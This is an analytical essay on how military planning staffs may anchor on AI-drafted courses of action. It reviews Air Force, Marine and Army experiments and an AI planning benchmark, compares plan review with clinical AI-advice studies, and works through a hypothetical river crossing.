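In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments with AI planning tools, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The problems were smaller than those an Army staff spends a day on. They included planning a strike with a given set of aircraft and finding new bases for aircraft whose base had been damaged.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the third experiment, held in September. American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools, from six companies and one Air Force team, took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

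The 97% came from the best of several tools, while the 48% is the typical human result. The best human team might have done much better, and the average tool much worse, but the Air Force hasn't published either figure. It also hasn't said how many operators took part or how many plans it judged.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators and tools received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the company with the best tool first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives so that its software could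 use them. A staff would also need time for that work, which the comparison of 19 minutes with one minute leaves out.

The AI had done less well in the second experiment. The tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The third experiment would have been a poor test of whether the developers had fixed that problem, because its simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually.

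Producing plans this quickly leaves far more of them to check. Air University reports that in the second experiment, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. Even if a tool is right 97% of the time, a commander who receives ten plans from it has a 26% chance of getting at least one flawed plan, assuming the flaws are independent.

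Nobody reported how many of the flawed plans the operators noticed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a foundation to build on. Her trust in the tools grew. An operator who builds on an incomplete draft could anchor on it, but comparing AI plans with human plans can't detect this. To detect it, the Air Force would have had to compare the finished plans of operators who started from an AI draft with those of operators who started from nothing.

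The first experiment came closer because it looked at people working with the tools. They handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error", according to an earlier Breaking Defense report. These totals could rise even if the operators accepted most of the AI's mistakes, because many sound plans would outweigh them. To detect anchoring, researchers would have to match each invalid solution to the AI output the operator saw.

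### Planning teams at the Marine Corps staff college

Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe how the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a language model to a small number of student officers in four of its five planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. The college surveyed the students, and the vendor tracked how often they used the model.

The students used the tool most during mission analysis, when they were trying to understand the problem, and less once they were developing and comparing courses of action. They also used it more when the exercise gave them a role outside their own field. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when acting as a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialities. They found that the tool mostly repeated what they knew, and they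 often asked each other instead.

It makes sense for officers to seek help on the subjects they know least, but they are also less likely to notice mistakes there. An artillery officer, for example, is less likely to notice a mistake in a fuel estimate than one in a fire plan. If this pattern is typical, staffs will consult a language model mainly on subjects where they have little chance of catching its errors. The early-stage radiology residents in the Ankara study were in a similar position, and they were the most easily misled by wrong risk estimates.

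Students who kept using the tool in the later stages reported getting better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence may have improved the results, but students who got poor answers had probably stopped using the tool. Self-reports are also a weak measure of quality, because an answer with a hidden error looks as good as a correct one.

Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to use AI output at set points, including when they compare courses of action and assess risk. That might help students who never think to consult the tool, but it would also expose them to wrong advice they would otherwise never have read. The college did not compare plans made with and without the tool, so no one can tell from its records whether AI output anchored anyone.

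### Two mission analyses compared

The US Army's Command and General Staff College compared an AI-assisted team with an ordinary staff. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, describes the experiment. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the usual method, with minimal AI support. Two other students built a set of AI agents that read the same scenario and produced a parallel briefing. One agent covered the whole operation, a second covered intelligence, a third combined their work, and a fourth made the slides.

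The staff of 14 took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours, while the team of two took two hours, or four person-hours. The team spent its two hours setting up the agents and generating the products, with no separate time for checking them. A headquarters would have to add the time its officers need to verify the briefing.

The article rates the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. A score of 100% means an exact match with the human products, so the score measures similarity, not correctness. The AI would lose nothing for overlooking a task that the staff also overlooked, and its score would fall if it found a task that they had missed. The article gives no method for calculating the percentages, and the experiment involved only one human team and one AI team.

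The comparison exposed an important omission in the AI briefing, which lacked elements such as risk assessments because the students' instructions to the agents had gaps. The omission would have been easy to see next to a human briefing, but a staff with only the AI's version would have had to notice it unprompted.

The article acknowledges the risk of automation bias but argues that rigorous human validation would reduce it. The experiment didn't test this, and it couldn't have detected anchoring, since the two teams worked separately and neither had to review the other's draft. Small Wars Journal (2026), part of the same article series, covers a wargame at the college in November 2025. It credits AI with greater output and "deeper doctrinal application among novice planners", but a staff could improve on both and still accept a flawed plan.

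Omissions also seem to be common when language models do this kind of work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten invented military crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Another language model marked the answers against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of the requirements. About 60% of the failures on required points were plain omissions and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, though 28% could not be classified.

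The models met 72% of the requirements about limits that the documents stated outright, but only 31% of those about what the commander would need to know before making later decisions. The word limit may have forced some omissions, but the models were also weak on the requirements about later decisions in briefings that stayed under the limit. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the US military. They had no human-written briefings for comparison, so the test doesn't show whether a human staff would leave out less. It does suggest that an experiment that plants only false statements as errors would miss omissions, the most common fault in these drafts.

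### A flawed plan at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) gives the clearest account of officers holding on to a bad machine plan. It describes a wargame about the Pacific, played at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 by a team from a course for theatre-level staff officers. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the players from using it because of problems in an earlier exercise. The players asked it for a solution as soon as they were allowed to.

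Donovan's plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. About 30 minutes into play, the team realised the plan wouldn't work. Even then, one member defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

Nobody had planted the error, which makes the episode more realistic than most experiments. But Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and describe no comparison team. Players who had drawn up the same flawed plan themselves might have taken just as long to abandon it. The observers also couldn't tell whether the players were anchored to the plan or deferring to the machine. The team found the flaw by playing the plan out, which slightly supports the wargame that the Army's planning process already requires.

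Wilcox and Metcalf describe a second exercise, held on 1 July, in which Army strategists in training proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and a facilitator pointed out the omission at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that the model failed because it can only extend patterns in its data and can't make the leap of inference a new situation demands. But the students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise is no evidence that people do better. It is more convincing as an example of a staff and its AI making the same omission, which checking one against the other would not correct.

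The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. It might have been even milder without Donovan, but the exercise had no unaided group for comparison. Still, a staff can move far from an AI's first suggestion and miss something that the AI also left out.

### A brigade that developed its own courses of action

One Army unit, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, avoided starting from an AI plan. Three captains on its staff described its methods in an account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from its orders, prepare drafts for mission analysis and write up documents. The plans officer worked out the courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer, rather than asking AI for them.

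They used AI again once they had a concept. In one case, the plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added details and software transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades manage in such an exercise.

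The AI made serious mistakes. It gave units the wrong designations, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance), invented names for control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. But the captains were describing their own staff's work, they give no count of the errors, and they couldn't have listed any that everyone missed.

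The section chiefs had helped to build the concept, so they knew roughly what the order should say. An officer who has just described a route will probably notice if the draft reverses it. Someone reviewing a plan that a model has devised doesn't have this advantage, because they first learn of the route from the draft and have to work out independently whether it makes sense.

Keeping AI out of course-of-action development prevents a machine's plan from anchoring the staff at that stage, but if the AI's mission analysis omits a task, every course of action could omit it too. The captains call this separation their most important finding. Their account supports it as a workable method, since the brigade finished its orders quickly. But the exercise had no similar brigade that let AI propose courses of action, so it couldn't have detected anchoring or shown that the separation reduced it.

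### No planted-error test of a drafted plan

A search of the web, PubMed and preprint archives found no study in which researchers planted a flaw in a machine-drafted military plan and counted how many officers caught it. The search did not cover the older human-factors literature on unreliable military decision aids, which may include such a study. The flight-planning experiment by Layton and colleagues used a similar method, but its participants were airline pilots.

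Some laboratory studies use a much simpler military choice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a decision aid recommends one uncrewed vehicle for a mission as Plan A and offers another as Plan B. Participants decide whether to accept the recommendation, which is sometimes wrong. Australian defence staff advised the researchers on the displays. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* used a similar task with 142 university students, who chose vehicles for 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The missions without recommendations provide a baseline for unaided performance, which the officer trials lack.

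A related experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that participants used advice more accurately when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. Showing the system's confidence in each recommendation had no net benefit. When confidence was low, participants rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the right advice.

Researchers can count both kinds of mistake in these tasks because one of the two vehicles is the better choice and participants can compare their listed capabilities. But an officer reviewing a full course of action may have to notice that the best option isn't on the list.

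## How reviewing a drafted course of action differs from making a diagnosis

Without an experiment that plants errors in a drafted plan and tests whether reviewers catch them, predictions of how officers would handle such a plan have to start from the clinical experiments and adjust for the differences between the two jobs. Some of these differences should make reviewers anchor more on the draft and others less, while a few mainly make anchoring harder to detect.

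### Whether anyone learns the right answer

A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a mammogram was cancer, but a plan can seldom be tested so conclusively. If a brigade takes a hill, nobody finds out whether another plan would have taken it with fewer casualties. If the attack fails, the fault may lie with the plan, the weather or the troops. Many plans are never carried out.

In campaign planning, which sets a command's objectives and priorities over a long period, there may be no right answer to find. Drawing on his work as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that a campaign design can only be plausible, given assumptions that may turn out to be false. Commanders can't work out from more data which of two competing objectives matters more, because that is a choice they make and answer for.

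The main effect of having no known right answer is that anchoring is harder to detect. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated without one. A researcher can still measure how far a staff's plan moved towards the draft, but not whether the move was a mistake. Anchoring may also grow stronger over time. Radiologists can learn from biopsy results which AI marks to discount, but a planner who never finds out that a draft was poor has no reason to trust the next one less.

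The difference is smaller at lower levels of command, where much of a plan consists of facts. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025) recalls that when he commanded a tank company, the operations officer chose a firing position for his tanks, and Pitts pointed out that a large hill stood between it and the objective. An officer can check a flaw like that against the map, much as the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study could follow a marked vessel through the scan. A flaw in the plan's priorities is more like a mammogram category that is off by one step, an error that even experienced readers often accepted.

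### Many linked choices

An officer who rejects the crossing site in a draft plan also has to redo the routes, timings, fuel estimate and artillery support, whereas a radiologist who rejects a suggested category only has to pick another. That extra work gives the officer a reason to keep the draft even without trusting it, so anchoring should be stronger than in diagnosis, especially close to the deadline. Pitts describes how plans become harder to correct over time. A hard question asked when subordinates brief their plans is inconvenient, but the plan can still be fixed. At the rehearsal, the same question is awkward and requires an amended order, and once the operation has begun, it is even harder to act on.

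Errors are also harder to find in a longer draft. Suppose a draft contains 50 factual claims, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 39%. An officer who checks ten claims at random has a 20% chance of checking a particular wrong one. If all ten are correct, the officer may trust the other 40 more.

An error in one part of a plan can clash with another part, and the people who have to carry out the plan may notice. Pitts watched a battalion rehearse a night attack in which four companies had to follow the same route into a town. At the end, one company commander asked which company would go first, and the battalion's senior officers realised that they had never decided. He had a practical reason to notice the gap, because he had to fit his own part into the plan. Clinicians in the experiments had no colleagues in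 that position. Subordinates offer some protection against missing details, but they are less likely to reopen the choice of objective or route, because they usually see the plan after the commander has approved it.

Anchoring is also harder to recognise in a plan with many parts. A staff might rewrite half of a draft and believe it had judged independently, while leaving the main idea unchanged. The doctors in the intensive-care simulation similarly rejected a dangerous dose but still moved their own prescriptions towards it.

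### Evidence that the model has already summarised

In the imaging experiments, clinicians could see the scan alongside the AI's answer. A staff usually can't see the enemy and works from reports instead. If a model summarised those reports before drafting the plan, the draft and the evidence for checking it both come from that model. A report that the model left out of the summary will probably be missing from the plan too, so an officer who compares the two will find that they agree.

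This difference should make anchoring both stronger and harder to detect, and it may matter more than any of the others. An officer who has only the model's summary has no other evidence to weigh against the draft, so accepting a flawed draft would be a different mistake from automation bias, although the plan would be just as bad. Training the officer to be more sceptical would do little good, but providing the original reports and time to read them might help.

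Staffs used to have some protection against error because their sections kept separate records. USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM 40A Intelligence* (2026), an unofficial draft manual for Army users of the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, describes intelligence sections that each kept their own databases and their own picture of the threat. Analysts had to reconcile these, which left them less time for analysis. Shared data saves that work. But when two sections disagreed about the position of an enemy battalion, the staff knew that at least one of them was wrong. With a single shared picture, a staff could lose that warning unless some officers still form their own view from the raw reports. The manual offers no evidence on whether shared data has made threat pictures more or less accurate.

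### Groups and rank

Most of the clinicians made their diagnoses alone, whereas a draft plan passes through several specialists. Suppose each of five officers has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw. If they review the draft independently, the chance that all five miss it is 17%. If an officer who spots it speaks up only half the time, the chance that nobody mentions it rises to 44%. If the evidence of the flaw is in a report that none of them has seen, adding officers would hardly help.

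Under the wargaming rules in a 2015 handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, officers must not let "their sense of what the commander wants" influence them, or defend a course of action just because they developed it. A machine-written draft should make the second rule easier to follow, since criticising it embarrasses no one in the room. But if the commander has already praised the draft, criticising it means disagreeing with the commander.

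The handbook also requires the staff to tell the commander about any significant disagreement over which course of action to recommend. That works only if the people who write the briefing know about the disagreement. After the rehearsal that Pitts watched, the four company commanders stayed behind to settle other serious gaps in the plan among themselves, and none of what they agreed reached the battalion's leaders.

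A group could therefore make anchoring weaker or stronger, and the clinical experiments give little help in predicting which. But they do give a reason not to be reassured when officers who have read the same draft all endorse it. The draft may have anchored all of them, so five endorsements are closer to one independent check than to five.

### An enemy who looks for the gap

An enemy who works out where a plan is weak can attack there, whereas a tumour doesn't move to the part of the breast that the AI failed to mark. An overlooked enemy option is therefore more likely to matter if the plan makes it attractive to the enemy. This makes relying on a draft more dangerous, even if it doesn't make officers rely on it more.

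Automated scoring can hide this danger. COA-GPT, an experimental system from the Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to draft courses of action and then tests them in a simulation. According to Gallitelli, a plan earns ten points for destroying an enemy force or taking key terrain and loses ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The system also counts casualties on both sides. Gallitelli objects that destroying many enemy units might make a plan look better than one that goes around them and avoids a fight with heavy losses. He also argues that the scoring is based on the assumption that the battlefield is fully observable and every action has a clear effect, and that it leaves out what Clausewitz called friction, the accidents and confusion that disrupt plans in war.

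A staff could anchor on the score as well as on the plan. A high score only shows that the plan did well against the enemy behaviour in the simulation, and a real opponent may behave differently. Running the simulation more times would make the score more precise but would not correct for that difference.

Wargaming can also be a safeguard, because an officer plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail. No one in the clinical experiments had a comparable role. Whether this weakens anchoring depends on how freely that officer can choose what the enemy does.

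### Few cases and an unknown error rate

Radiologists may read thousands of scans, but few officers have planned many large battles. Pitts writes that the staffs he observed had always just formed and were going through the planning process for the first or second time. Their commanders had more experience, though not always of the terrain or mission at hand. Appleget, Kline and Burks, who want officers to do more wargaming, quote a Commandant of the Marine Corps who said that "arguably our greatest deficiency" in training leaders was practice in making decisions against a thinking enemy. In the clinical studies, less experienced readers generally followed wrong advice more often, at least when experts had something specific to check. Anchoring should therefore be stronger among officers who are new to the kind of operation they are planning.

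Officers with few cases also learn little about how reliable the tool is. Suppose one draft in ten has a serious flaw. A commander who uses the model for ten plans has a 35% chance of receiving no flawed drafts, and so may believe the model is reliable. A radiologist who reads 100 scans with an AI that is wrong just as often is almost certain to encounter several errors, and later tests will reveal some of them.

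The clinical experiments also contained more errors than a good tool should make in daily use. In most of the planted-error experiments, the advice was wrong in an eighth to half of the cases. Participants who noticed several errors may have become more careful, so a clinician using a more reliable system might check less and accept a larger share of its mistakes. The total harm could still be smaller because the system would make fewer mistakes.

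That reassurance may not extend to drafted plans. In the benchmark of mission analyses, even the best model failed to meet many of the experts' requirements, and one serious gap is enough to make a plan fail. Staffs may therefore receive flawed drafts at least as often as the clinicians received wrong advice, although a benchmark can't show how often a model would err in a real headquarters. Frequent flaws won't necessarily make staffs more careful, because the most common flaws in the benchmark were omissions, which are easy to overlook.

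### Several options and the account from US Forces Japan

Clinicians in the experiments usually saw one proposed answer, whereas a staff normally develops several courses of action. Having alternatives should weaken anchoring, provided they are independent and evaluated fairly. The airline pilots whose computer automatically suggested a poor route looked at other routes, but some rejected them for faults less serious than the danger they overlooked in the computer's route.

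Gallitelli notes that a staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can draft dozens. But if every draft rests on the same assumption about the enemy, 30 drafts offer no more protection against a mistake in that assumption than one does. Testing whether the courses of action are distinguishable won't reveal a shared assumption, because the test covers differences between the plans, not between their assumptions. Army guidance allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action.

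Denzel's account from US Forces Japan shows both the value and the limits of having several drafts. His team worked mostly on classified networks, where it had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, and it also tried other models. The team asked the models to define the command's roles, missions and functions. This was difficult because the command prepares forces for war, manages an alliance and carries out policy, often at the same time and under different authorities.

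Each answer was orderly and defensible, but each failed at some point, usually because it put one role above another that mattered as much. For example, one framing might treat relations with the Japanese government merely as support for combat readiness, and another might do the reverse. Because new framings took little effort to produce, the planners could compare many and ask why each failed. In the end, they recommended none of them and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

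The method worked because the framings had different flaws. If every framing had neglected the same role, the planners would not have discovered this by comparing them, just as three models with a shared blind spot can all approve the same wrong diagnosis. The planners also knew the command well enough to see what each framing distorted, whereas a newly arrived officer might have accepted the first one.

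Denzel concludes that the mission itself could not be explained in any single way, and that neither the prompts nor the data were at fault. He may be right, but he describes no test that would rule out a weakness in the models. He also doesn't compare the team with one that worked without AI, which might have reached the same three roles by arguing about them. His account usefully describes how experienced planners worked with several drafts, but it is much weaker as evidence that the method produces better plans.

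He also describes a kind of flaw that the clinical experiments did not include. A draft can give every objective similar weight, cover every task and contain no false statement, yet leave open which objective takes priority when there aren't enough troops for all of them. An officer who checked the draft line by line would find nothing wrong. Denzel has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision, even though they would presumably agree that a machine can't make one. He wants staffs to show commanders where each AI framing fails and what has to be given up, in a form that others can audit. The clinical evidence gives almost no basis for predicting how often reviewers would notice this kind of flaw.

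### The case that staff procedure already protects

The U.S. Army described its planning process as a systematic way to apply critical and creative thinking when it introduced its 2023 planning handbook. Defenders of the process can point to detailed rules that clinicians in the experiments did not have. Under the 2015 handbook, the staff must brief the commander on the reasons for each course of action, the facts and assumptions behind it, and at least two enemy options, including the most likely and the most dangerous.

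The staff then wargames each critical event in three moves. One side acts, the other reacts, and the first side responds. Officers record strengths and weaknesses as they emerge, and they reject any course of action that proves infeasible, unacceptable or unsuitable. They must also avoid reaching an early conclusion and then collecting facts to support it, an instruction that comes close to a written rule against anchoring. If the commander later changes the chosen plan, the staff must wargame the new version.

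The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has replaced the manual chapters from which the handbook took these rules, but it still teaches the same three ways of dividing a battlefield for a wargame. The procedure has also worked with an AI draft, when the team at the Army War College found the flaw in its plan by playing the plan out.

The main objection is that staffs often carry out the procedure badly. Protection Professional Bulletin's *War Gaming*, a 2025 article by an Army captain, says that analysing courses of action is the least understood step in the process and that units seldom practise it. Army schools teach no standard wargame for it. The article adds that few people in today's Army have fought a large conventional war, so few have the experience to overrule an unrealistic result.

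Pitts writes that the wargame usually takes place in the middle of the night, and that the participants soon begin to answer "no change" when their turn comes. The planner gratefully writes that down, and the staff approves a plan that lacks important details. The gaps appear during the operation, when the headquarters loses radio contact with its companies or the mortars run out of ammunition because nobody decided when to send more.

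Lack of time can't explain every failure. Pitts saw an airborne battalion prepare to seize an airfield. Its plan covered the parachute drop in detail but included little for the airfield itself beyond a route and a circle on the map. Graduates of the Army's staff college and its course for captains had written the plan weeks in advance, and an experienced commander had approved it. After the exercise, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used. They produced a much better one in 15 minutes, though by then they knew what had gone wrong.

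Both authors want staffs to improve, and coaches at training centres see newly formed staffs under hard conditions, so the examples may be worse than average. Neither author counts how often wargames find or miss a flaw. The *Bulletin* article concedes that units may be analysing courses of action well enough in their own way. Both accounts also describe staffs working without AI. A staff that would have missed a gap in its own plan may be no worse off for missing the same gap in a model's draft.

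AI could make the procedure work better or worse. Denzel points out that when a coherent plan took a long time to write, planners had to dwell on the difficult issues. If they have a finished draft on the first morning, they may brief it before anyone has thought those issues through. But if drafting takes one hour instead of six, the staff could spend the other five on a wargame in daylight, when people are alert. The procedure should protect staffs that use the saved time this way, but those that use it to finish earlier may be less protected than before.

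### An invented river crossing

Suppose a brigade has two days to cross a river and take a town on the far side. The staff gives a language model the brigade's orders and 60 intelligence and engineer reports. The model summarises the reports, then drafts a course of action in which two battalions cross on a floating bridge and a third follows to take the town. The draft cites crossing doctrine correctly. It lists a defence of the far bank as the enemy's most likely option and a tank attack on the first battalion across as the most dangerous.

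The draft leaves out a third enemy option. According to one engineer report, which the model omitted from its summary, enemy troops hold a dam upstream. They could wait until the first battalion had crossed, then release enough water to sweep the bridge away and cut that battalion off.

The table gives the most relevant clinical finding for each point at which the staff might notice the omission:

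| Point in the process | Clinical finding | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer checks the citations | Physicians often gave up right answers when a citation looked convincing | Miss | Low |
| The staff screens the draft | Readers found fewer cancers when the AI had marked nothing | Miss | Moderate |
| The intelligence officer lists enemy options before reading the draft | Radiologists who answered first still gave up many right answers | Possible catch | Low |
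| The brigade engineer reviews the crossing | Experts resisted wrong advice better when they had something specific to check | Possible catch | Low to moderate |
| Someone mentions the dam | Neuroradiologists dismissed false marks that they could check on the scan | Catch | Moderate to high |
| The commander decides without hearing about the dam | No close equivalent | Miss | Low |

An officer who looks up the citations will find that they are genuine and support the draft. The check is worth doing, but sources on how to cross a river won't show who controls this one. Confidence in the prediction that the officer will miss this omission is low, because the dermatology experiment did not assign convincing citations at random, and its physicians were judging a stated answer rather than looking for missing information.

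The plan then passes the five screening tests in the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*. It is suitable because it takes the town, feasible because the river can be crossed at its present level, and acceptable because of the losses expected against both listed enemy options. It is also distinguishable from the staff's other courses of action, and complete because it covers all the tasks. None of the tests checks whether the list of enemy options is complete. An engineer judging feasibility might still ask whether the river could rise.

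A miss at this stage is likely, mainly because of how the tests are written. The mammography result suggests that an orderly draft may also lead officers to search less beyond it. That experiment was small, so it supports the direction of the prediction but can't be used to estimate the probability of a miss.

Much then depends on who plays the enemy in the wargame. According to Marine Corps University, a Marine commander's guidance sets which courses of action the staff will test against which specific enemy threats. If the staff here takes those threats from the draft, the officer playing the enemy will defend the far bank in one round and attack with tanks in the next. The staff might then move its anti-tank missiles forward. That would improve the plan against the tanks and make the staff more confident in the crossing, but still no one would have mentioned the dam.

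An officer who is free to play the enemy from the map might start by asking what the enemy controls along the river. The *Bulletin* article calls for thinking players like this, who look for weaknesses to exploit. The 2015 handbook also allows for them. It calls for as many enemy options as necessary, with a minimum of two, and describes a good wargame as one that identifies or confirms the most dangerous option. A staff that treats the draft's two options as final would meet the minimum but would not check whether another option is more dangerous.

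The intelligence officer is most likely to notice that the draft omits the dam if they have read the original reports and listed the enemy's options before opening it. The clinical evidence for answering first is discouraging, but it comes from cases where the AI's grade openly conflicted with the radiologist's. Here the draft only leaves something out, and keeping an extra item on a list may be easier than defending a grade against a conflicting one from an AI. No experiment has tested this, so the prediction could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

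Once someone mentions the dam, the staff is likely to handle it well. The engineer can find out how much water the dam holds and how quickly the river would rise at the bridge. Experts resisted wrong advice on definite questions like these. The staff could still fail, because it also has to act on the answer, which might mean discarding a day's work late at night.

The omission would also distort the choice between courses of action. Suppose the staff's second option is to cross above the dam, after a longer march. The lower crossing has an 80% chance of success if the enemy leaves the dam alone and a 20% chance if it releases the water. The upper crossing has a 70% chance either way. If p is the probability of a release, the lower crossing's chance of success is

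0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

The lower crossing is the better choice only if p, the probability that the enemy uses the dam, is below one in six. A staff that hasn't thought of the dam in effect sets p at zero and recommends the lower crossing. But an enemy who watches the bridge go up has a strong reason to use the dam, so p may be close to one. In that case the lower crossing has about a 20% chance of success, while the staff's comparison table shows 80%.

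The commander sees the results last, in a decision briefing that covers the staff's assumptions, the wargame and the risks of each option, all drawn from work that left out the dam. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* lists force protection among the commander's possible criteria, but scoring the plan on it doesn't help if nobody has identified the threat from the dam. A commander who has crossed defended rivers before might ask what could cut off the first battalion, but one without that experience would probably approve the plan. The clinical studies offer little guidance here, because their participants judged the AI's advice directly, not after a staff had reviewed, improved and endorsed it.
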